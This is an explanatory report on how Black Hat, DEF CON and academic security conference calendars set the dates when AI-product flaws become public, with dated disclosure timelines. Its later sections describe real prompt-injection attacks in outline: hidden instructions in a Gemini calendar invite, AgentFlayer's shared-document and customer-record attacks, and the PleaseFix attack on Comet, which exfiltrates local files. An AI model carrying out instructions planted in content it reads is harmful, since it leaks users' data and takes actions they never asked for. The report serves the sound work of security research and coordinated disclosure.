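# Conference Talks and Paper Deadlines as Disclosure Deadlines for AI Flaws

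## What a disclosure deadline is, and when a conference date acts as one

Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which people who find a security flaw in a product tell others about it. Usually the researcher who found the flaw writes to the vendor, waits while the vendor works on a repair, and then publishes. Researchers also want to present their findings at conferences, which include Black Hat and DEF CON each August and academic conferences through the year. So the date the public learns of a flaw may depend on when a talk takes place, and hardly at all on the vendor's progress on the repair. This happens with browsers, phones and AI products, though AI products add some complications.

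### What counts as a flaw in an AI product

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. A chatbot is a model surrounded by web pages, accounts and databases, and a mistake in any of these can let one customer read another's conversations.

The model introduces other kinds of flaw. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system carries them out. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. In training-data extraction, an attacker queries a model until it reproduces parts of its training data, which may include private information. These flaws can cause harms as concrete as those of any other bug. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt injection that ends with an attacker running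 code on someone else's machine.

Vendors do not always count AI flaws as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts outside reports of some AI-specific problems that do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, including prompt injections that reliably take over a user's agent. Access-control bugs go to a separate programme, SecurityBrief UK reported, and some general bypasses of content policy are out of scope. A vendor may therefore see no need to fix a new jailbreak before a researcher's disclosure deadline.

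Most people use AI models as hosted services, meaning software that runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can change such a service without users installing anything. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), contrasts this with internet-connected devices, where a repair may require new firmware or even a new device. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988.)

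But a vendor that can deploy a repair in an afternoon must first find one. A language model processes its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, with no firm boundary between them. The vendor can filter out the reported attack or train the model against it, but a reworded version may still get through. CERT/CC met an extreme case with classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a neural network through many small corrections. All of them are vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has adjusted to cause a wrong answer. It was not even clear whom to notify, because the people who devised the algorithm do not run the products that use it.

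Flaws in hosted models also have fewer public records. OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, to flaws in software it distributes but not to problems on its servers. For some flaws in hosted models, the researcher's talk or paper may be the only record.

### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, distinguish three ways of handling a flaw. In private disclosure, the researcher tells the responsible party and never publishes. Attackers don't learn of the flaw from the researcher, but the vendor can ignore the report. (In CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, the same term means that a vendor warns only its own customers.) In full disclosure, the researcher publishes every detail at once, with little or no warning to the vendor.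 This forces the vendor to act, but it also lets attackers know of the flaw before anyone has repaired it. In coordinated disclosure, also known by the older name "responsible disclosure", the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes later, usually on an agreed or announced date.

Disclosure deadlines exist because private reports alone did not work well. Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, recalls that software companies used to ignore such reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical. Companies fixed flaws once researchers published everything. On Schneier's account, coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before publication, but it works only while the threat of publication remains real.

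Schneier advocates full disclosure, but Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software, reports a similar experience and has a good deal of data. It says its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day limit. By July 2025, only 95 of 2,131 reports under that limit had become public without a patch, and one vendor's response time had improved by 40%. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group. Google Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

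Coordinated disclosure does not require a fixed date. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, sets no strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor does not respond.

### Policy deadlines, event deadlines and embargoes

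A policy deadline is a publication date set by a stated rule that counts from the day of the report. For example, Project Zero reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 17 July 2025, and its 90-day rule set the deadline at 15 October. The team listed both dates on its *Reporting Transparency* page (2025).

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix could change the disclosure date. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, users got another 30 days to install it, and the details came out on day 77. Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of that arrangement in *Policy and Disclosure*. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, with rare exceptions. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*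 (2026) cuts the AI company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Both organisations say the main reason is that AI models can now find vulnerabilities, so somebody else is more likely to find the same one while the vendor is still working on it.

Silvanovich also had a practical reason. Project Zero and the vendor often exchanged several messages to agree on whether a bug was fixed. This was hardest for code that, like most AI products, runs where the public can't see it and never ships to users.

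An event deadline is a publication date set by a talk, a paper's release or another scheduled event, whatever the state of the fix. Project Zero's new rule, a policy deadline, also disregards the fix. The two kinds of deadline differ in how they treat the notice period, which is the time between the report to the vendor and the first public account of the flaw. A policy deadline keeps the notice period constant, so a later report means later publication. Under an event deadline the publication date stays the same, so a researcher who reports a week later gives the vendor a week less notice.

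An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding or a paper private until a given date. A researcher can set a deadline alone, but an embargo needs the other side's consent. The parties can also renegotiate it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, encourages renegotiation when a vendor needs time to develop and test a fix. If a researcher and a vendor both promise to stay silent until the day of a talk, the talk date is both an embargo date and an event deadline.

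An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. The Decoder reported in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that in 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim negotiated a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

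### An example with dates

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an AI assistant, follows a 90-day disclosure policy and has a conference talk on 6 August. If the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor on 1 March, the 90 days end on 30 May, 68 days before the talk. The policy sets the deadline, and the flaw is already public by the time of the talk. If the researcher reports it on 20 June, the 90 days end on 18 September. The talk comes first, so the vendor has 47 days instead of 90.

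| Report to vendor | Policy deadline (90 days) | Talk | Date that binds | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 30 May | 6 August | 30 May (policy) | 90 days |
| 20 June | 18 September | 6 August | 6 August (talk) | 47 days |

The changeover is at 8 May, 90 days before the talk. For any report made after that day, the event deadline comes before the policy deadline. A shorter policy moves the changeover closer to the conference. The June report would fall due on 20 July under a 30-day rule and on 4 August, two days before the talk, under a 45-day rule, so the policy deadline would come first in both cases.

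This assumes that the researcher has a policy and keeps to it. A researcher without one, who reports on 1 March and stays silent until the talk, gives the vendor 158 days. An event deadline is short only when the researcher reports the flaw late.

### When an event date works as a deadline

A conference date works as a deadline for a vendor only when somebody set it for reasons unrelated to the fix, the researcher would lose something by moving it, and the vendor knows about it.

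If a researcher and vendor choose a disclosure date based on when the patch should be ready, they can postpone disclosure if the patch is delayed. OpenAI asks for this approach in reports about its own products, with the company and researcher working out a disclosure timeline once a sufficient mitigation is in place. Conference organisers, however, choose their dates without knowing that the flaw exists.

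A conference date acts as a deadline when the researcher would lose something by delaying disclosure past it, such as a speaking slot, a publication, or the credit for being first. A researcher with none of these at stake can grant another month as soon as the vendor asks. CERT/CC, in *Disclosure Timing*, writes of "seemingly inflexible deadlines" before conferences. Speakers can in fact withdraw or cut material, so how firm the date is depends largely on how much the researcher would lose.

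A vendor that first hears of a flaw during a conference talk never had a deadline to work to, so the researcher has to name the date in the report or soon after. Vendors can partly anticipate these dates. CERT/CC often sees reports increase a few months before the big conferences and advises vendors to know the schedule.

### Three borderline cases

**A talk may come after the fix has shipped.** If the vendor knew of the talk while still working on the fix, the date was a deadline and the vendor met it. Once the fix ships, the date is only a publication date. When users install the software themselves, some remain exposed until they update, which is why Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details. Silvanovich argues that this wait no longer helps, because attackers with AI models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. A fix to a hosted service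 reaches users without any action on their part, so there is little reason to wait if the fix is complete. A fix for a prompt injection may block only the version in the report. The talk can then lead people to search for variants, so the vendor still has reason to treat the date as a deadline.

Some talks name the product but withhold the method. At Black Hat in 2006, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch showed a video of an attack that took over an Apple laptop in under a minute. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, shared an essay that called this sort of demonstration "faux disclosure". Whether such a talk counts as disclosure depends on how much a hint gives away, and specialists disagree about that. CERT/CC advises researchers against such hints, because in its experience a skilled person who knows that some feature of a product has a flaw can find it. Google Project Zero considers that an announcement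 such as "I just reported a vulnerability in the Android media server" would not materially help an attacker. The team acted on that view in a trial announced by Willis (2025), publishing the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report.

CERT/CC's position looks the stronger of the two now that AI models have made it much easier to search for flaws. Either way, the talk ends the notice period because it is a public account of the flaw. It is an event deadline for disclosing that the flaw exists, but the method can stay private until a later date.

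**A preprint posted before the talk.** A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, often on the arXiv server, before or apart from formal publication. Lent and colleagues treat such a posting as public disclosure, rightly, since anyone can read it. If the researcher in the example reports on 20 June and posts a preprint on 10 July, the notice period is 20 days, and the talk on 6 August no longer determines it. It is less clear whether 10 July was itself a deadline. Authors can usually post a week later without losing anything, and then the date fails the test of loss. It passes if they are racing another group to be first, and if they have told the vendor which day they mean to post.

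## How conference calendars fix the day a flaw becomes public

Conference organisers set their dates many months ahead, and researchers who want to present have to fit their findings around those dates. At Black Hat and DEF CON, two hacker conferences held in Las Vegas, the talk is often the first full public account of a flaw, so the details often come out in early August. At academic security conferences, the paper matters more than the talk and can go online months before it.

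### Black Hat, from proposal to talk

Proposals for Black Hat's 2026 Las Vegas event were due by 20 March, according to a member of its review board in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Blackhat and Human Factors*. Black Hat (2026) released the line-up on 2 June, and the briefings, its peer-reviewed talks, took place on 5 and 6 August. Speakers therefore had to propose their material at least 138 days before presenting it, and the line-up was public for the last 64 of those days. The public had less warning the year before, when Black Hat (2025) released the line-up on 25 June, 42 days before the briefings began on 6 August.

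Black Hat's other events follow nearly the same timetable. *SecTor 2025 CFP Preparation Doc* gives the dates for its Toronto conference, and Black Hat has a similar document for its London event in December 2026.

| Event | Proposals close | Abstracts or line-up public | Talks begin | Close of call to first talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat USA 2026 | 20 March | 2 June | 5 August | 138 days |
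| SecTor 2025 | 16 May | after decisions in August | 1 October | 138 days |
| Black Hat Europe 2026 | 22 July | from 1 August, if the speaker agrees | 9 December | 140 days |

Twenty weeks is long by the standards of disclosure policies. A researcher who reported a flaw on the day the Las Vegas call closed would reach day 90 on 18 June, 48 days before the briefings. A researcher who finished the work in March and followed a 90-day policy could publish well before August, but Black Hat gives speakers a reason to wait.

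On the London form, Black Hat asks whether any of the content has already appeared, where it appeared, and what percentage of the submission is new. It also asks speakers to list everything they plan to publish before the event, including blog and social media posts, and how much each is expected to disclose. Black Hat explains that its audiences "expect research they haven't seen before". This is a strong preference but not quite a ban. According to the board member at Shostack + Friends Blog, Black Hat prefers fully original work but will consider a new talk designed for its audience.

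The preference for fresh material can harm the vendor when it is combined with a policy deadline. A researcher who always publishes 90 days after reporting, and who wants the finding to be new on 5 August, can't report it before 7 May. Under a 45-day rule the earliest date is 21 June, and under a 30-day rule it is 6 July. If the researcher found the flaw in February, the vendor loses months it could have used to work on a repair. Shorter policy deadlines, such as the ones Anthropic and Project Zero have announced, increase the temptation to delay reporting.

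The researcher could instead report in February and stay quiet until August, which gives the vendor more time than the policy promises, or publish on the policy date and offer Black Hat additional new material. It's hard to tell how often people hold a report back instead of doing either. CERT/CC's observation that reports rise a few months before the big conferences is consistent with people holding reports back, but also with researchers finishing their work only because a talk is coming.

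In a separate part of the London form, speakers declare whether the talk discloses a new vulnerability and, if it does, supply the technical details, the affected systems and the potential impact. They also state whether they have disclosed it, when they notified any vendors, the current status and whether a patch exists. Black Hat adds that it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", but it sets no minimum notice period for vendors on the form. The review board evaluates every submission, so by the closing date its members may know the details of a flaw that the vendor has not yet heard about.

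### What a published abstract gives away

Once Black Hat accepts a talk, it puts the abstract on its website. On the London form, it asks for 75 to 300 words stating the problem, the approach, the findings and why they matter. It also asks for a sharp, accurate title so that practitioners know exactly what the talk covers. This is awkward for a speaker presenting an unfixed flaw, because the title gives attackers the same information.

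On 25 February, Black Hat (2026) previewed the briefings for its Singapore event, 57 days before the talks began on 23 April. One entry advertised four zero-day vulnerabilities in Windows Admin Center, a Microsoft tool for managing servers. (A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor did not know of, or had no fix for, when it came to light.) According to the entry, attackers could completely compromise a customer's own machines and its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including through attacks that cross from one customer to another. Black Hat did not say in the preview whether the flaws had been patched.

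Two other entries revealed different details. One, for a talk on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, gave the name of the attack and the mathematical trick behind it but didn't list the vulnerable products. The other, for a talk on smartphones, announced a single flaw in the code that runs when a phone starts up, affecting several manufacturers, but didn't name them. Speakers evidently have a lot of freedom in how they write these entries, whatever the form asks for.

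If the speaker never contacted the vendor, the public abstract may be the first the vendor hears of the flaw, and it can then write to the speaker and ask for details. A vendor that has already had a private report learns little from the abstract except that the date is now firm and public. An attacker can't usually get the details by asking, but the abstract is the kind of hint that CERT/CC warns against. The extra weeks of public notice are therefore mostly a disadvantage for a vendor that already knew about the flaw.

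Describing a flaw in a title or abstract is probably riskier for some AI flaws than for ordinary bugs. An attacker who reads an abstract about a memory error in a server must still find the faulty code and write a working exploit. An attacker using prompt injection needs to know which assistant is vulnerable and where it picks up outside text. If the title gives both, much of the remaining work is trying different wordings.

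Speakers can limit the damage from an early abstract by holding it back for a while or by writing it vaguely, though a vague abstract may do worse with a review board that wants details. Black Hat asks on the London form whether it may publish the title and abstract immediately on acceptance. If the speaker agrees, both may appear online from 1 August, more than four months before the talk. That date applies only to speakers who hear early, since Black Hat promises decisions by 25 September. If the speaker refuses, Black Hat gets in touch before publishing.

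The remaining details come out soon after the talk. At the Singapore event, Black Hat promised that by eight o'clock the next morning it would post any slides and papers speakers had supplied.

### DEF CON's many calls

DEF CON begins as Black Hat ends, and in 2026 it ran from 6 to 9 August. Its first calls for content opened on 5 February, according to the news items on DEF CON's *Call for Hosts* (2026) page. In *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!*, posted on the official forum, the moderator sleestak promised that the call for papers would follow shortly.

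The main call covers only part of DEF CON. Volunteers also run villages, areas devoted to a single subject such as AI or application security. Each village can choose its own speakers, so a researcher who misses one deadline can often try another. The 2025 event had 874 sessions across 61 tracks and villages, according to *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), in which Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, studied conference talks.

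Some calls for proposals close very late. AppSec Village's *Call for Proposals* closed on 31 May 2026, 67 days before DEF CON opened. In 2025 Wall of Sheep, the group behind the Packet Hacking Village, closed its call on 30 May and planned to publish its list of talks a week later, about two months before the event. MEACS (2026), a community of Middle Eastern and African security researchers, took proposals until 21 July, only 16 days before the conference. A vendor that first heard of a flaw on that closing date would have had about half the shortest notice that Project Zero or Anthropic plans to allow.

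That is a worst case, and MEACS does consider responsible disclosure when it reviews proposals. Still, the DEF CON calendar sets almost no minimum notice period. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI assistant in mid-July has missed the Black Hat deadline by four months but can still present the flaw at DEF CON, in the same city and the same week as Black Hat.

Researchers can also give related talks at several events. Wall of Sheep accepts a repeated talk if a fifth of the material is new. In 2026 HD Moore spoke at both Black Hat and DEF CON under titles that begin with "Lights Out". If two talks disclose the same flaw, the vendor's notice period ends with the earlier one.

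People in the room at a Black Hat or DEF CON talk hear everything, but everyone else may wait a long time. Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 briefings in 2025, but Semgrep found that the videos took seven months to reach YouTube, though people with passes could watch sooner. At DEF CON, the fastest villages had a median delay of 61 days, and two-thirds of the programme never became available. These delays do not give a vendor extra time, because anyone in the audience can repeat the method, and attackers can buy tickets too. However, people who defend the affected systems and did not attend may struggle to find out what the speaker showed.

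### AI's share of the talks

AI takes up a growing share of these programmes. One security vendor counted 35 AI talks among Black Hat's 121 briefings in 2026, or 29%. Semgrep used a single list of 27 topics to classify 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 at Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller conference in the same week. The share of talks that discussed AI or machine learning rose by ten percentage points between the two years.

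All of the growth was in talks about attacks. Semgrep counted 23 AI talks with an offensive slant in 2025 and 47 in 2026, while those with a defensive slant fell from 19 to 17. It classified the talks by searching for offensive and defensive vocabulary, a crude method, and for 2026 it had little more than titles and abstracts to search. Semgrep also sponsored all three events and sells AI security tools. Still, the number of offensive talks roughly doubled, so there would be an increase even if a fair number of talks were misclassified.

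The number of talks that disclose a flaw in an AI product each August must be a good deal smaller than these figures suggest. Semgrep describes Black Hat's 2025 programme as split between AI as a target and AI as a tool. A talk about using a language model to find bugs in a router counts as an offensive AI talk, but the vendor with a deadline is the router's maker.

### USENIX Security: two cycles and an optional embargo

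Academic conferences work from papers, and reviewers need months to read them. USENIX, an association for computing researchers, runs one of the main security conferences, the USENIX Security Symposium. Attacks on machine-learning systems are in scope if they matter to systems security more broadly. In its call for papers for the 2027 edition, USENIX offers authors two submission cycles, both leading to the same symposium in Denver on 11–13 August 2027. (The PDF version, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), has April in its header, which is a misprint.)

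Both cycles follow the same steps. Reviewers reject some papers early. The remaining authors answer the reviewers' questions in a rebuttal period and then learn the decision. Some acceptances depend on changes that a committee member, called a shepherd, must approve. Finally, the authors submit the camera-ready version, the text that USENIX will publish.

| Step | Cycle 1 | Days since submission | Cycle 2 | Days since submission |
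|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper submitted | 25 August 2026 | 0 | 26 January 2027 | 0 |
| Early rejections | 6 October | 42 | 9 March | 42 |
| Rebuttal period ends | 12 November | 79 | 15 April | 79 |
| Decision | 3 December | 100 | 6 May | 100 |
| Final paper due | 14 January 2027 | 142 | 3 June | 128 |
| Last day to request an embargo | 11 February | 170 | 1 July | 156 |
| Symposium opens | 11 August | 351 | 11 August | 197 |

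USENIX puts cycle 1 papers on its website after the final paper deadline in January, so a vendor that hears of the flaw on submission day has at least about 142 days before the paper comes out. It releases cycle 2 papers on the first day of the symposium, which gives a vendor told on submission day 197 days. USENIX doesn't name a publication day for cycle 1, and authors have until 11 February to ask for an embargo, so some of those papers may well appear a few weeks after the January deadline.

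An embargo keeps a cycle 1 paper off the website until the symposium opens, which gives the vendor 351 days from submission. To request one, the authors email USENIX after handing in the final version. USENIX lists no grounds that they must show, and it doesn't require a request from the vendor.

However, the embargo always ends on 11 August, whether or not a fix exists, so the authors are swapping one event deadline for another. They must also decide by 11 February whether to ask for it. If the vendor discovers in March that its repair has failed, it is too late to ask, and USENIX may already have put the paper online. Under the published schedule, the embargo gives cycle 2 authors no extra time, because their papers come out on 11 August anyway.

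Authors who wait also risk another group publishing a similar attack first, since seven months is a long time in AI security. Those who skip the embargo may want to avoid this, and may have nothing against the vendor.

Attack code can follow a different timetable from the paper. USENIX expects authors to make their artifacts (code, data and anything else readers need to check the results) public "on paper acceptance". If taken literally, this rule puts a cycle 1 attack tool online in early December, six weeks before the final paper is due. USENIX makes an exception for material that would help attackers, so authors can hold such code back. An author who releases it on acceptance anyway could unintentionally end the notice period at day 100.

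### IEEE S&P: publication soon after acceptance

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) is run by IEEE, a professional association for engineers, and takes papers twice a year. The final version of an accepted paper is due about five weeks after the decision, and IEEE then publishes it immediately in its online library, free to read.

Authors had to finish their papers at least a month before the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) opened on 18 May. First-cycle authors submitted by 5 June 2025 and handed in final versions by 17 October, 134 days later and seven months before the symposium. Second-cycle authors submitted by 13 November 2025 and handed in final versions by 17 April 2026, 155 days later and a month before the symposium. The full papers were available before the talks, which at S&P last perhaps five to seven minutes.

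The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) keeps the same arrangement for 2027, when it meets in Montreal from 17 to 19 May. Its call for papers does not describe an embargo like the one USENIX offers. An AI vendor that wants to know when an S&P paper will appear should therefore ask for the camera-ready deadline rather than rely on the symposium dates.

All these figures assume that the authors tell the vendor about the flaw on the day they submit. The vendor has more time if they tell it earlier, and the next table shows how much time it loses if they wait.

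| Conference and cycle | Vendor told at submission | Vendor told as rebuttals close | Vendor told on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security '27, cycle 1 | 142 days | 63 days | 42 days |
| The same, with an embargo | 351 days | 272 days | 251 days |
| USENIX Security '27, cycle 2 | 197 days | 118 days | 97 days |
| S&P 2026, first cycle | 134 days | 53 days | too late under S&P's rules |
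| S&P 2026, second cycle | 155 days | 59 days | too late under S&P's rules |

The S&P figures in the middle column count from the day rebuttal text was due, which is also the last day S&P normally lets authors notify the vendor.

Peer review takes so long that a vendor told about the flaw on submission day always gets more than Project Zero's traditional 90 days. A vendor told as the rebuttal period closes gets less than 90 days in three of the five rows. So the academic calendar isn't especially hard on vendors, and the short notice periods come from authors who wait to see whether the committee will accept the paper.

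A vendor can start repairing a flaw without knowing when the paper will be published. The authors don't know whether they have a publication date at all until the decision arrives, on day 100 at USENIX. Waiting until then is understandable, but the uncertainty is a better reason to leave the date out of the report than to delay the report.

### When submission is already publication

Reviewers for USENIX Security and S&P must keep submissions confidential, but some machine-learning conferences make them public. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, has in past years run its reviewing on a public website called OpenReview. Anyone could read the anonymized submissions while the reviewers were still working on them.

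At a conference that reviews in the open, an attack paper becomes public around the submission deadline, so the later dates for acceptance, the camera-ready version and the talk don't affect how much notice the vendor gets. An author who tells the vendor on submission day gives it days or weeks of notice. To give 90 days, the author would have to report the flaw about three months before submitting, when many teams are still running experiments.

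Rejection doesn't help the vendor if the paper was submitted through a site that makes submissions public, because people will have read it by the time the committee turns it down. At USENIX, a rejected paper goes back to its authors, who can keep the flaw private.

If a company finds an attack on its own model among the public submissions and the authors never contacted it, the company won't know whom to email because the paper is anonymous. The company can read the method, as attackers can, but it can't easily ask the authors for their test prompts or tell them that a fix is a week away.

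### What moves the dates

The expected publication date in a report to a vendor is only a forecast, and it most often turns out wrong because the paper is rejected. USENIX bars papers rejected in cycle 1 from cycle 2 of the same year, and IEEE makes authors wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting to S&P.

A rejection can delay publication by months. If a team submitted a paper on an attack to S&P on 13 November 2025 and told the vendor that day, an accepted paper would have come out around 17 April 2026, giving the vendor 155 days. If S&P rejected it in March, the team couldn't resubmit there until November, so it could revise the paper and send it to USENIX in August 2026. If USENIX accepted it and the team didn't request an embargo, the paper would come out some time after 14 January 2027, at least 427 days after the report.

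A paper's rejection may be lucky for the vendor, but it would be a mistake for the vendor to relax. The authors can post a preprint the next morning. They have just lost the publication they were waiting for, and a preprint would quickly establish that they were first.

**Preprints and talks during review.** USENIX and IEEE both let authors post a preprint and give talks while a paper is under review. Either can make the flaw public months earlier, and USENIX's embargo doesn't help if the same text is already on arXiv. The 351 days in the table run until USENIX publishes the paper, and the vendor gets all of them only if the authors publish nothing elsewhere.

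Part of the trouble is that conferences and vendors can mean different things by "published." USENIX asks authors for the right to publish their work first but permits preprints, so it evidently doesn't count a preprint as publication, though a vendor has to. Black Hat is closer to the vendor's view because it counts a blog post as prior release.

The two definitions favor giving the talk before publishing the paper. Academic committees often don't treat a Black Hat talk as publication, the review board member writes in Shostack + Friends Blog, so researchers can present a finding there and publish the paper later, after checking with both sides. In 2026 a team could have given a talk in Las Vegas on 5 August and submitted the paper to USENIX 20 days later. If the team reversed the order, it would have to persuade Black Hat that the talk was still new. A flaw that suits both audiences will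 therefore tend to become public at the hacker conference, so the vendor should count back from August even if the researchers are academics.

Reviewers at the USENIX and IEEE conferences aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, which limits how openly authors can discuss a flaw during review. USENIX explicitly lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to vendors "or the public" in this period, but asks them not to time publicity in a way that seems meant to reveal their identity to reviewers. IEEE mentions only vendors when it permits disclosure, and it asks authors not to advertise their results widely and to contact the chairs if they need an exception.

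Both conferences allow anyone to report a flaw, but their rules discourage publicity during review. If a vendor fixes a flaw in the second month of review and wants to thank the researchers in a blog post, they would normally welcome the credit, but they may prefer that the company leave out their names or wait. If the company waits, users learn about the flaw later than they could have.

S&P also tells authors to leave full CVE identifiers out of their submissions. A reviewer who looked one up could find an advisory that credits the people who reported the flaw. The CVE record may already be public, so the rule doesn't keep the flaw secret, and it doesn't change when anything comes out. But reviewers can't simply look up the number to see whether the vendor knows about the flaw and has fixed it, so they have to rely on what the authors tell them.

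Flaws in hosted AI services often have no CVE number, so a reviewer who wants to know who found a flaw in a chatbot would do better to search the Black Hat programme than a CVE database.

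## AI product exploits released at Black Hat and DEF CON

At the Las Vegas conferences in 2025 and 2026, researchers released attacks on AI products from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller companies. For some of them, the researchers have also published the dates when they told the vendor, got a reply and saw a fix. These dates show how much notice each vendor had and give some idea of whether the talk affected when the fix arrived.

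### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's email and calendar and control devices in the user's home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation, which Gemini would read and follow when the user asked about upcoming meetings. The researchers, working only on their own accounts, got Gemini to delete calendar events, start a video stream and open the windows of an apartment. They demonstrated 14 attacks and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical.

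The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025 through Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, and asked a few Google employees to escalate the report. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations, the same period its Project Zero team then allowed other vendors. The researchers agreed, and they met with Google by video on 6 March.

The researchers did not publish when the 90 days ended on 23 May. On 26 June Google asked them to include a statement in the paper saying the company had deployed several defences, including extra confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers gave their talk at DEF CON in August and posted the paper on arXiv on 16 August.

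Google therefore had about 165 days before the August conferences, about 75 more than it had asked for. The researchers mention no second request from Google in their account of the disclosure. They may have been waiting for their conference slot, or for defences that weren't ready in May.

On their website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair also reproduce a longer statement from Google, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that a coming publication hurried a vendor. Google wrote that it had set "aggressive timelines" and was speeding up mitigations already in progress "in preparation for the coordinated disclosure". Google doesn't say whether it was working towards 23 May or August, and it had good reason to look diligent because the statement would appear beside the research. It also called the attacks theoretical, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14.

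Google itself tested the defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The researchers judged that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium on their scale.

### AgentFlayer: several vendors and one date

Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents, presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at Black Hat on 6 August 2025, with co-founder Michael Bargury and researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat as speakers. Zenity (2025) described the attacks as "0click", meaning the victim does not have to click on anything the attacker sends. In one, a shared document made ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive for access keys and send them out. In another, a planted customer record made Salesforce's Einstein assistant change customers' email addresses to route their messages through the attacker's server.

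The talk set the same publication date for every vendor, regardless of its progress. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* gives Zenity's account of the vendors' responses and includes replies that two vendors sent after the article first appeared.

| Product | Response, according to Zenity | Vendor's reply to SecurityWeek |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Patched | None reported |
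| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Patched | None reported |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | "Won't fix" | Fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 |
| Gemini (Google) | "Won't fix" | Recently deployed defences that fix this type of issue |
| Cursor, a coding tool | "Won't fix" | None reported |

Zenity and Salesforce contradict each other. If Salesforce is right, it fixed the flaw 26 days before Zenity presented. Both companies may be sincere, because Salesforce claims to have fixed only "the specific issue" and Zenity may have meant the underlying weakness. Google's reply is hard to date and may refer to the same defences it built around the time of the calendar report.

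Zenity has a strict standard for fixes. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the company distinguishes soft boundaries, such as extra training or a filter, which make a bad action less likely, from hard boundaries, which make it technically impossible. A vendor that adds a filter may therefore report a fix that Zenity doesn't recognise as one.

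SecurityWeek does not give the dates when Zenity reported the AgentFlayer exploits to vendors, so the vendors' notice periods cannot be calculated. The time between a fix and a talk can be calculated in only one case.

### PleaseFix: one browser in March, five in August

Zenity's next big release was a family of attacks on agentic browsers, which it calls PleaseFix. In these browsers, an AI model reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms on the user's behalf. The first target was Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. An attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation, and when the victim asked Comet to accept it, hidden text led the browser to open private files on the victim's computer and send their contents to the attacker.

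Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* has an unusually full timeline. Zenity sent the report through Bugcrowd, a company that handles incoming flaw reports for vendors.

| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the flaw | 0 |
| 21 November | Bugcrowd raises its severity to P1 | 30 |
| 4 December | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix | 43 |
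| 20 January 2026 | Zenity's 90 days end | 90 |
| 23 January | Perplexity issues a fix | 93 |
| 27 January | Zenity finds a way around it and extends the deadline to 120 days | 97 |
| 11 February | Perplexity issues a second fix | 112 |
| 13 February | Zenity confirms that it works | 114 |
| 3 March | Zenity publishes | 132 |

Perplexity missed the original deadline by three days, and Zenity extended it a week after it had expired. Zenity then waited 12 days beyond the extended deadline. It was evidently willing to let a policy deadline pass when a fix was close, and no talk was near enough to make the delay a problem.

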